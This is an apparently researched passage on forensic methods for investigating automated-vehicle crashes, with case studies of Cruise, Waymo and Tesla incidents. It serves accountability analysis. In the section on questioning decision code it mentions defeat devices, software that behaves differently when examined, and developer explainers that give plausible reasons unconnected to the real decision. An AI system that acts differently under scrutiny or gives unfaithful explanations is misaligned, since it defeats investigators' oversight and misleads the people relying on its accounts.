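2. Align the clocks of all the devices that kept a record.
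3. Separate measurements from interpretations. Laser reflections and brake pressure are measurements, while "bicycle", "static" and "collision imminent" are conclusions that software drew from them. Even a car's logged speed can be an interpretation, because it may come from wheels that are sliding.
4. Compare each account with physical evidence that the ADS did not produce, such as tire marks, damage, video from a nearby building or another company's recorder.
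5. Replay the recorded sensor data through the preserved software and check that it produces the logged outputs.
6. Change one factor at a time in simulation and observe whether the crash still happens.
7. State what remains undecided. Kacianka and colleagues accept that "We do not know" may sometimes be the best available answer.

Checking a log against physical limits can be very simple. Suppose a log shows the Tempe car slowing from 20 to 15 m/s in 0.4 seconds, a deceleration of 12.5 m/s². Police found that the car could brake at only about 9.0 m/s² on that road, so a speed or a time in the log must be wrong. Outside evidence also needs checking, since a witness can lie and somebody can edit a video.

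### How a 0.3-second clock error reverses the story

Suppose the perception computer and the brake controller keep separate logs, with the following invented entries.

| Event | Device | Time in log | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake requested | Brake controller | 21:14:07.25 | 21:14:07.25 |
| Object detected | Perception computer | 21:14:07.40 | 21:14:07.10 |
| Jolt of impact | Brake controller | 21:14:09.60 | 21:14:09.60 |
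| Jolt of impact | Perception computer | 21:14:09.90 | 21:14:09.60 |

Both devices recorded the same impact, but the perception computer's timestamp was 0.3 seconds later, so its clock was ahead. As a result, the uncorrected logs show the car requesting braking 0.15 seconds before it detected the object, which could lead an investigator to conclude that the operator braked or that the car was slowing for another reason. After the correction, detection comes 0.15 seconds before the braking request.

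The correction has its own error. If each device checks for a jolt every 0.05 seconds, either one may record the impact up to 0.05 seconds late. The offset is then between 0.25 and 0.35 seconds, so detection came 0.10 to 0.20 seconds before the request. If the corrected gap had been only 0.03 seconds, the order would be uncertain. A DSSAD's time stamps could not be used to order events this close together across devices, because Regulation 157 allows them to be off by a second.

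Investigators also need to know what each time stamp refers to. A perception module may stamp an object with the time the laser pulses returned or the time it finished processing them, perhaps a tenth of a second later. Even if the time stamps correctly show that the module detected the object before the car braked, they don't prove that the detection caused the braking.

Software that aligns logs automatically can introduce errors too. The analysis tool in *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) divides a recording into 0.08-second frames and moves every message to the start of its frame. If a module sent nothing during a frame, the tool copies the module's last message. This makes the modules easy to compare, but it erases the order of events within a frame and can make an old message look current. Investigators should therefore keep the original timestamps alongside the aligned ones.

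### Replaying the drive and changing it

Investigators can test a subsystem's account by running the recorded sensor data through the preserved software and comparing the results with the logged outputs. Playing back the logged outputs only repeats the system's own account. A small mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Feng and colleagues note that two runs with the same setup can differ, so investigators should repeat the test several times.

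Recorded sensor data stop being valid once the replayed car behaves differently from the real one. If it brakes earlier, for example, its cameras would have recorded the scene from different positions. To test such a change, investigators need a simulator that generates new sensor data. ROCAS, a tool by Feng and colleagues, rebuilds the scene from the car's recorded position and the boxes it recorded around other vehicles. In a real crash, this reconstruction could omit the most important object. If perception never detected a pedestrian, there would be no recorded box for the pedestrian, and investigators would have to add them from other evidence.

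ROCAS then searches for changes that prevent the crash. In one example, the open-source driving system LAV stopped unexpectedly in a roundabout. ROCAS first changed only the surroundings. Removing a red truck ahead prevented the stop, which identified the truck as the trigger. ROCAS then put the truck back and changed the software's settings. Raising the maximum speed made no difference, but raising the braking threshold prevented the stop. The truck looked partly like a red traffic light, so a neural network had put the probability that the car should brake at around 0.2. The software braked for anything above 0.1.

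A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising candidates, carries out both searches. It has to find the smallest changes that prevent the crash, because keeping every vehicle parked would trivially prevent any crash.

Apollo has 1,114 settings, so ROCAS first narrows the search to one module. It compares the messages from the crash with those from the nearly identical run without a crash and scores the difference between each pair from 0 to 1, averaging the differences at each level of the message. For example, if two planning messages have the same lane number but one of their four path points differs, the score is (0 + ¼)/2, or 0.125. Some differences are noise, so the tool looks for a sudden jump in the scores. It then works back from the control commands to the module whose output jumped first. This reduced the number of settings to search by 86% on average. Without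 this step, the search found no answer within 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated collisions and emergency stops whose causes earlier research had confirmed. ROCAS found a responsible setting for each of ten of the 12 types of case, though three types account for 116 of the cases. In the second-largest group, with 37 cases, Apollo treated a slowly moving car as stationary. In the paper's example, the other car was moving at 0.98 m/s and the limit for counting as stationary was 0.99 m/s. For the remaining two types, no setting could have prevented the collision because the software lacked a necessary feature, such as a way to avoid vehicles approaching from the side or behind.

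Changing a setting can prevent a crash even if that setting wasn't wrong. In another case, LAV stopped for a traffic light that it should have ignored, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.10 to 0.90. With that setting, the car might drive through a real red light unless the network's confidence was at least 90%. The changed settings did better than the originals in 200 regression tests, but those tests were slight variations of the original runs, so they are weak evidence about ordinary red lights. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to work out why the setting mattered.

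ROCAS can trace a failure to a module that contains a neural network, but it can't explain the network's mistake. In an end-to-end system, it can find only the triggering object. In the Tempe crash, it might have found the one-second braking delay if Uber had stored the delay as a setting. It would not have found that the tracker discarded old positions if that behavior was part of the code.

### Diagnosing a crash from the recording alone

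ACAV analyzes a recording of the crash without rerunning the crash itself. It first discards the parts of the recording that seem irrelevant, such as driving with no other vehicle nearby. In tests, this removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of the safety-critical ones. For each suspicious frame that remains, the tool compares the car's predictions and plan with what the other vehicles did later in the recording.

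The tool runs a fixed series of checks on how the car handled the other vehicle in the crash. It first checks whether the car gave that vehicle an "ignore" priority, then whether the plan looked clear only because the predicted path was wrong. If the prediction was right, the tool checks whether the car made a risky decision, such as overtaking at a junction, or left too little room. If the plan was also safe, it checks whether the car failed to follow the plan. For each frame, the tool reports the fault that matches the first "yes".

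In one simulated crash, Apollo overtook a vehicle at an intersection without predicting the path of a second vehicle. By the time it predicted that path correctly and decided to yield, it was less than 14 metres away and travelling at 39 km/h. The tool cut this recording from 17 seconds to 4 and attributed the crash to faulty prediction, a bad overtaking decision and skidding.

Sun and colleagues report that ACAV found causes in 103 of 110 simulated crashes. All the crashes happened in rain or snow, and the tool listed loss of control among the causes in all 103 cases, so a program that could detect only loss of control would have had the same success rate.

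They also deliberately put eight faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes, which makes a better test. The tool's accuracy was 96.44% for faults in prediction and 85.73% for faults in planning. But these faults were blatant, such as assigning "ignore" to every other road user, and none was in perception. The team also counted a cause as the main one if it lasted much longer than the others, although a brief error at the wrong moment can matter more than a long one.

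ACAV can work with learned modules because it needs only their messages, but those messages don't show why a network made a bad prediction. In Tempe, a similar comparison would have exposed the wrong predicted path, since Herzberg's later recorded positions contradicted it. The comparison would not help if the car never detected the person, because ACAV relies on later detections to establish what happened.

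The choice of what to log also limits the diagnosis. When Sun and colleagues applied ACAV to Autoware, the messages had no fields for an obstacle's priority or for the planner's high-level decision, so the tool could identify only three of its five kinds of fault.

### When a factor counts as a cause

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes. An investigator can work out what would have happened otherwise by setting one variable to a different value and recalculating everything that depends on it. In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) distinguish general causes from causes in a particular case. A model may show that texting makes crashes more likely, but an investigator also needs the facts of Alice's crash to establish actual causation, meaning that her texting caused that crash.

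The test of whether the outcome would still have happened without a factor fails when two factors are each sufficient, as in the roadworks example. In the Tempe crash, the suppression rules in Uber's software (the one-second delay and the ban on braking merely to reduce severity) and its low jerk limit are a similar pair if the outcome is defined as an impact at more than 30 mph. The impact speeds below follow from the earlier braking calculations.

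| Suppression rules | Low jerk limit | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 39 mph |
| Removed | Kept | 31–35 mph |
| Kept | Removed | About 39 mph |
| Removed | Removed | About 22 mph |

Removing either feature alone leaves the impact above 30 mph, so changing one factor at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Under Joseph Halpern's current definition of actual causation, a cause is a minimal set of factors that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome, and the investigator may hold other variables at their actual values. Here the set contains both features, so each is part of the cause. Step 6 should therefore include combinations of factors whenever single changes have no effect.

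Under the definition, both failures to brake count as causes, because earlier braking by either the ADS or the operator could have prevented the crash. The definition doesn't divide the blame between them. The NTSB made a further judgment when it named one as the probable cause and treated Uber's failings as contributing factors.

Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied a formal model to a case inspired by the Uber crash while the investigation was still under way. They wrote the model in Z, a notation for specifying software, not as a structural causal model. The model lists the car's components, the people and companies connected to them, and the accounts available, such as the system log, video and the driver's testimony. A person or company is responsible for a component if they have information about it and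 could correct its behavior. Under one definition of accountability, they are accountable for any event the component caused.

The model doesn't identify which component caused the event, which is the hardest part. A separate algorithm or a person reading the logs has to do that. Kacianka and Pretschner also say they filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions. One of their log entries records that the lidar detected a pedestrian, but according to the NTSB, Uber's software never labeled Herzberg as one. The example shows how to state a question about accountability precisely, but it can't be used as evidence about the crash. One useful feature is a separate set for events that somebody recorded but the car's own system missed.

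Kacianka and colleagues build causal diagrams directly from logs. They draw a node for every logged fact, a solid arrow for each causal link the log shows, and a dashed arrow for each link that should have occurred according to the system's design or the laws of physics. In Tempe, an investigator could have drawn a dashed arrow from "collision imminent" to hard braking. The lack of a matching solid arrow would have pointed to the suppression rules.

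A structural causal model can include a neural network as one of its equations, since investigators can rerun the network with a different input. Rerunning it shows what the network would have produced, but not why. People have to choose the variables and specify how they are connected, and a factor they leave out can't be identified as a cause.

### Questioning the decision code

A simulation tests one scene at a time. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, present a tool called soid that can answer a question about a whole range of scenes at once. It runs the decision program with symbols in place of some inputs and records which conditions lead to which decision. This method, symbolic execution, turns the relevant part of the program into a logical formula, Π. An automated solver then checks whether

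(φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) ⇒ β

is true in every case. Here φ describes the imagined scenes, F is the scene that really occurred (which the question excludes), and β is a behavior, such as entering an intersection. If the statement is false, the solver returns a specific scene in which the car would have behaved differently. An investigator can also ask whether there is any scene in which the car might have shown the behavior.

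Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way entered an intersection because another car was signaling a right turn, but the other car went straight. They trained three versions of the first car. The standard version received large penalties for crashing, the impatient one earned rewards only for speed, and the pathological one earned large rewards for crashes. The statement that moving would probably not cause a crash could explain the decision of either the standard or the pathological car, but the solver's answers distinguished all three versions.

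| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car signaled? | No | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Would it also have moved wherever the other car was within a set range? | No | Yes | No | 166–220 |

These were small learned decision models in a toy environment, so the method works on some learned components. But allowing one position to vary made the answers more than 20 times slower. Judson and colleagues acknowledge that such verification needs much more computing than ordinary testing and is harder to scale. Their results give no evidence that the method could handle a full camera network, which has far more inputs.

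The tool also starts from the scene as the car perceived it, so it can't show whether that perception was correct. It holds the surroundings fixed after the chosen moment, so it can show what the car would have decided but not whether that decision would have prevented the crash.

The method would suit hand-written braking rules better. For the Tempe crash, an investigator could have asked whether, 1.2 seconds before impact, any label would have made the car brake hard at once. If the code matched Uber's description of the suppression rule, the answer would have been no, which would have shown that correcting the label alone could not have helped by then.

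### Who gets to ask the questions

Gilpin wants people to be able to challenge a machine's explanations in adversarial proceedings, and solver-based questioning is one way to do this. The investigator chooses each question after learning the answer to the last, as a lawyer does in cross-examination. Judson and colleagues argue that questioning a car with formal methods is even better than questioning a human witness, because "while the human can lie, the car cannot".

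That is true only if the code and logs examined are the ones from the crash, which their method assumes. The strongest objection to the idea is that the developer controls the logs, the simulator and the program that produces the explanation. The developer can gain an advantage without falsifying anything, by omitting a field from its logs, using a simulator in which dark clothing is easier to detect than on a real street, or supplying an explainer that gives plausible reasons unconnected to the decision.

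Each part of the objection needs a different remedy. To protect the logs, the car could send a cryptographic fingerprint of them to an outside body immediately after a crash. Any later edit could then be detected, because the edited logs would no longer match the fingerprint. This would not fix entries that were already false or missing when the fingerprint was made. Dealing with those requires both rules on what to record and outside evidence.

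For checking the code, Judson and colleagues point to verifiable computation, which can prove that a particular program produced a particular output. They also warn of defeat devices, software that behaves differently when it is being examined, as in diesel cars that detected emissions tests. Comparing the program's output with the car's logged commands would help expose such software if the logs are genuine.

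The opposing side should be able to use its own simulator, based on measurements of the road, the light and the car's brakes. If the two simulators give different results on whether the car could have detected the pedestrian in time, the court at least learns that simulation can't settle the question. The opposing side should also be able to test the developer's explanations. If the developer's explainer attributes the braking to a pedestrian, opposing experts should be able to rerun the preserved software without the pedestrian and see whether it still brakes. They would also have to check whether something else was sufficient to make the car brake.

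A developer might refuse access by claiming that its software is a trade secret. Courts can grant experts confidential access, and can hold a refusal against the company. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply. The manufacturer can still try to rebut that presumption.

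The objection is decisive against a proceeding that relies on the developer's explainer alone, but weaker against challenges based on the underlying records. Uber supplied the data that showed its system changing Herzberg's label, discarding her earlier positions and withholding braking, and the NTSB used those data to criticize Uber's design. An outsider can find a contradiction in a company's logs without trusting the company's explanation, but only if the company recorded both conflicting values.

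## Crash and incident investigations since 2023 in which accounts differed

After the Tempe crash, investigators could work from Uber's own logs. Some later investigations have been harder because people disagreed about what a recording showed or who had seen it, and in one case the company involved said it could not find the data.

### Cruise, San Francisco: a frontal collision that the car classed as a side impact

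On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She was seriously injured.

Most of the evidence comes from an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main part, and the engineering firm Exponent analyzed the car's data. Both firms were working for Cruise. This is a condensed version of Exponent's timeline:

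| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph; the Cruise car, in the next lane, is moving at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; last moment at which a braking command could have prevented contact |
| −0.3 | Last correct classification of her as a pedestrian |
| −0.25 | ADS brakes and steers right because the space ahead is occupied |
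| 0 | Impact at 18.6 mph; ADS concludes that the collision was on the car's side |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her, triggering the antilock brakes |
| 1.78 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | Car moves off to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates as her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | Car comes to rest |

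The car inferred where the impact had occurred from the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The lidar units that supplied those tracks could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, and the car therefore placed her at its side. Its rules called for a milder response to a side impact than to a frontal one, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

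The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover rule would have let it stay. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the car didn't classify its position as a place to stop.

Other data in the car conflicted with the side-impact finding. A quarter of a second before impact, the ADS had braked for something in front. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, and the ADS briefly detected the legs but never tracked them. These signals didn't rule out a side impact, since an object in front of a car can end up against its side, but they were a good reason for the car to remain stopped until it or a person had located her.

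The car finally stopped because a check for malfunctions, rather than for people, detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and classed this as a fault. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped there, because its programming allowed it to continue for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a safe place.

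As in Tempe, the software's label for the pedestrian was unstable. Exponent found that this didn't contribute to the dragging, because after a collision Cruise's rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. The relevant error was in the software's estimate of her position. A monitor that detected changing labels could have raised an alarm, but correcting the label would not have kept the car still.

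Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, since she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before impact and people typically need at least 1.1 seconds to respond even to an expected hazard. But it found that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise director posted in an internal channel that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. He inferred this from data sent to the company's remote assistance center. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators that day, according to Quinn Emanuel.

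Cruise's communications staff nevertheless kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", though the stop lasted about a twentieth of a second according to Exponent's timeline.

Cruise planned to play regulators a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras and wait for questions. In the meeting with NHTSA, the connection kept failing, and the presenter paused the video at the impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon.

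NHTSA's order requires a description of events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports also left out the dragging. A paralegal prepared both, and told Quinn Emanuel that he hadn't known about the dragging when he filed the first. Cruise included it in a third report on 3 November, after pressure from its owner, General Motors.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to its order, the video Cruise had shown it on 3 October ended at the vehicle's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees who discussed that meeting with Quinn Emanuel recalled that Cruise played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of the presenter's computer could not show which account was correct.

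On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a different video with six camera views, and an official reportedly objected that it wasn't the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. The objection supports Cruise's claim about which video it opened on 3 October, but it doesn't show that the video played to the end, or that anyone at the DMV noticed the dragging if it did. Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute beside the point because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud.

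Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

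The remote assistance staff might have provided another account, but the investigation couldn't establish exactly what they saw (Fortune, 2024). Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview them. Notes from Cruise's own interviews record one operator as saying that the pedestrian was "flung onto hood of AV" and that one could see and hear the bumps. Exponent's reconstruction puts her on the hood of the Nissan, so the operator or the note-taker may have confused the two cars.

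Outsiders can't fully check Exponent's work either. According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, Cruise released it heavily redacted, and Exponent is known for working with defendants. The redactions cover most of the description of how the collision detector works, including inputs that might have contradicted the lidar track.

### Waymo, Austin: a wrong answer to an ambiguous question

In the Austin case, unusually, the car's first response was right and a person's advice was wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

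According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

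The NTSB's account of the bus and the traffic is based on video, and the bus had cameras to record drivers who pass its stop arms. The video shows that the assistant's answer was wrong, but it can't show why. The NTSB's summary doesn't describe the images the assistant had or how long the assistant looked at them.

The wording of the question may not have helped, because it combined two claims, that the object was a school bus and that its signals were active. A single "No" left it unclear which one the assistant rejected. If the car had asked about each claim separately, it could have compared the answers with its own detections. It could easily have challenged a "No" to the first if its cameras had already identified the bus.

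The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing vehicles prompted the car to send its question, whereas the NTSB gives only the order of events. The Star's explanation is plausible, because cars driving past a bus are some evidence that its signals are off, but confirming it would require Waymo's logs.

The accounts also differ on blame. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026, but School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) treats the assistant's mistake as the established cause. That mistake doesn't explain why the car needed help with lights and stop arms that were plainly active, or why it accepted the answer.

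Other incidents suggest that the problem extends beyond one assistant. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. The 12 January incident followed that recall, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, writes that the recall did not fully fix the problem. He expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

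### Waymo, Santa Monica: the right speed and the wrong comparison

Eleven days later, another empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. School Bus Fleet quotes Waymo as saying that she "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV.

The NTSB's preliminary findings, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), support much of Waymo's account, based on footage from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign, then crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph before it braked, which matches the company's figure.

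The SUV's position affects how surprising it was that she appeared. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* repeats earlier reports that the SUV was double-parked. According to the NTSB, it was waiting in a line of traffic outside a school at drop-off time, where a driver might well expect a child to get out. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at the same school.

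Santa Monica Next also argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash, because the limit beside the school was 15 mph. The collision happened about 40 feet into a 25-mph stretch. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so if its speed was steady, the car left the slower zone 2 mph over the limit. But it had recently turned a corner and may still have been accelerating, and gaining 2 mph in 1.6 seconds takes only gentle acceleration. The car's speed log would settle the question, but the published facts don't.

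Waymo has also compared its car with a hypothetical human driver. The NTSB's findings include no impact speed and no such comparison, so they neither confirm nor refute Waymo's claim.

Any such comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose the child becomes visible 10 metres from the point of impact and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s² (both values are invented).

| Hypothetical driver | Impact speed |
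|---|---|
| Traveling at 17 mph, responds in 1.2 seconds | 15 mph |
| Traveling at 17 mph, responds in 0.8 seconds | 4 mph |
| Traveling at 13 mph, responds in 1.2 seconds | No impact |

The driver in the last row reacts no faster than the one in the first, but has slowed down because of the school. A comparison that gives the human the car's own speed therefore tests how quickly the car reacted but not whether it should have been going slower, which is the more important question here. NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash, and the NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

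### Tesla, Katy: two claims that can both be true

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a T-junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The speed limit was 30 mph.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the driver told the sheriff's office he had been using Tesla's automated driving technology. Three days after the crash, Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. According to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*, Elluswamy gave a speed of 73 mph and said the pedal was still pressed after the crash.

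In July, the NTSB published preliminary findings based on electronic data recovered from the car. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph. The data support both Tesla's account of the pedal and the driver's statement that he had been using the system.

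Press reports were imprecise about which Tesla product was in use and whether it stayed active. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using "Autopilot". Autopilot is Tesla's older and more limited driver-assistance product, and the NTSB names only Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that pressing the accelerator disabled the system, but the NTSB uses the word "overrode". A driver can override the software's control of speed while it continues to steer, and the NTSB hasn't said which functions were still active as the car left the road.

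Several reports also went further than the NTSB, which has not determined a cause. Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press story that interpreted the findings as suggesting the software wasn't to blame, and The Next Web's summary says the NTSB named the driver as the cause.

Pedal data can show how far the pedal moved, but not why. A driver who wanted to go faster, one who mistook the accelerator for the brake, and one who had lost consciousness with a foot on the pedal could all produce a reading of 100%. The Next Web reports that the driver's phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which fits a driver who wanted to go faster. His own account fits a loss of consciousness, as would a pedal that stayed down after the crash. Medical evidence and the full pedal trace could help distinguish between these explanations.

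The NTSB's summary doesn't mention any warning or automatic braking while the driver was accelerating toward a house. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) suggests that the car's response when it reaches the edge of the drivable area, a problem in an earlier Tesla case, may have played a role.

### Benavides v. Tesla: data that the company said it could not find

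That earlier case began on 25 April 2019 in the Florida Keys. A driver using Autopilot in a Model S dropped his phone and looked away. The car ran off the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing a young woman. According to Marquette University Law School, the car had detected that it was leaving the drivable area, but it gave no alert and its emergency braking didn't activate.

This is a cooperation failure in Gilpin's sense, since perception had the right information and nothing acted on it. The plaintiffs needed the car's data to argue this in detail, and Tesla claimed the data could not be found.

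Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed video, CAN data and other records into a single file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' reconstruction expert, recovered evidence from the Autopilot computer that the car had uploaded the file. Electrek accuses Tesla of years of deception, but these facts don't depend on its wording.

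The plaintiffs also hired greentheonly, a hacker with experience extracting data from damaged Teslas. According to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025), he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the key data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the file. The Post's report, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, says the file showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including the woman who died.

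The recovered records show that the data existed and that Tesla received them, but they are weaker evidence about motive. A car that routinely deletes a local file after uploading it may be doing so to free space, not because someone decided to destroy evidence. *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025) reports the expert's testimony that the automaker deleted the data, which could describe either case. It is harder for Tesla to explain why it later said it couldn't find the data when its server had received a copy.

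Koopman discussed the data recovery in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). He had no direct knowledge of the case but explained from similar work that a crashed Tesla "phones home" with some of its operating data. The Miami trial ended in August 2025 with a $243 million award against Tesla.

### Where the wrong accounts came from

The errors arose at different points. In San Francisco, the car misjudged where it had hit someone, and the company's account omitted what the car did next. In Austin, a person advising the car made the error. In the Benavides case, the car recorded the evidence and the company denied having it. The Katy driver and Tesla may each have told part of the truth, and the Santa Monica dispute is more about what a careful driver would have done than about what happened. Better explanations from subsystems would have helped most in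 San Francisco, where the car held contradictory information while it could still have stayed stopped.

Recordings outside the companies' control were important in nearly every case, including footage from cameras on a school bus, at a school and on a residential street, and a copy of the data from a wrecked car's computer. Even at Cruise, an engineer pointed out on the first morning that anyone could detect the car's second movement by comparing footage from before the impact with a bystander's video of where the car ended up. These sources were useful for establishing where vehicles went and when, but much less useful for establishing what a remote assistant saw, what a regulator noticed or why a driver pressed a pedal.

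These cases don't support a ranking of the companies. They were selected because accounts conflicted, so they don't show how often each company's vehicles crash or how often its statements are accurate. They also involve different kinds of system, since the Cruise and Waymo cars had no driver and the Teslas required one to supervise. For three of the five cases (Austin, Santa Monica and Katy), the NTSB has published only preliminary facts, which it may still revise.
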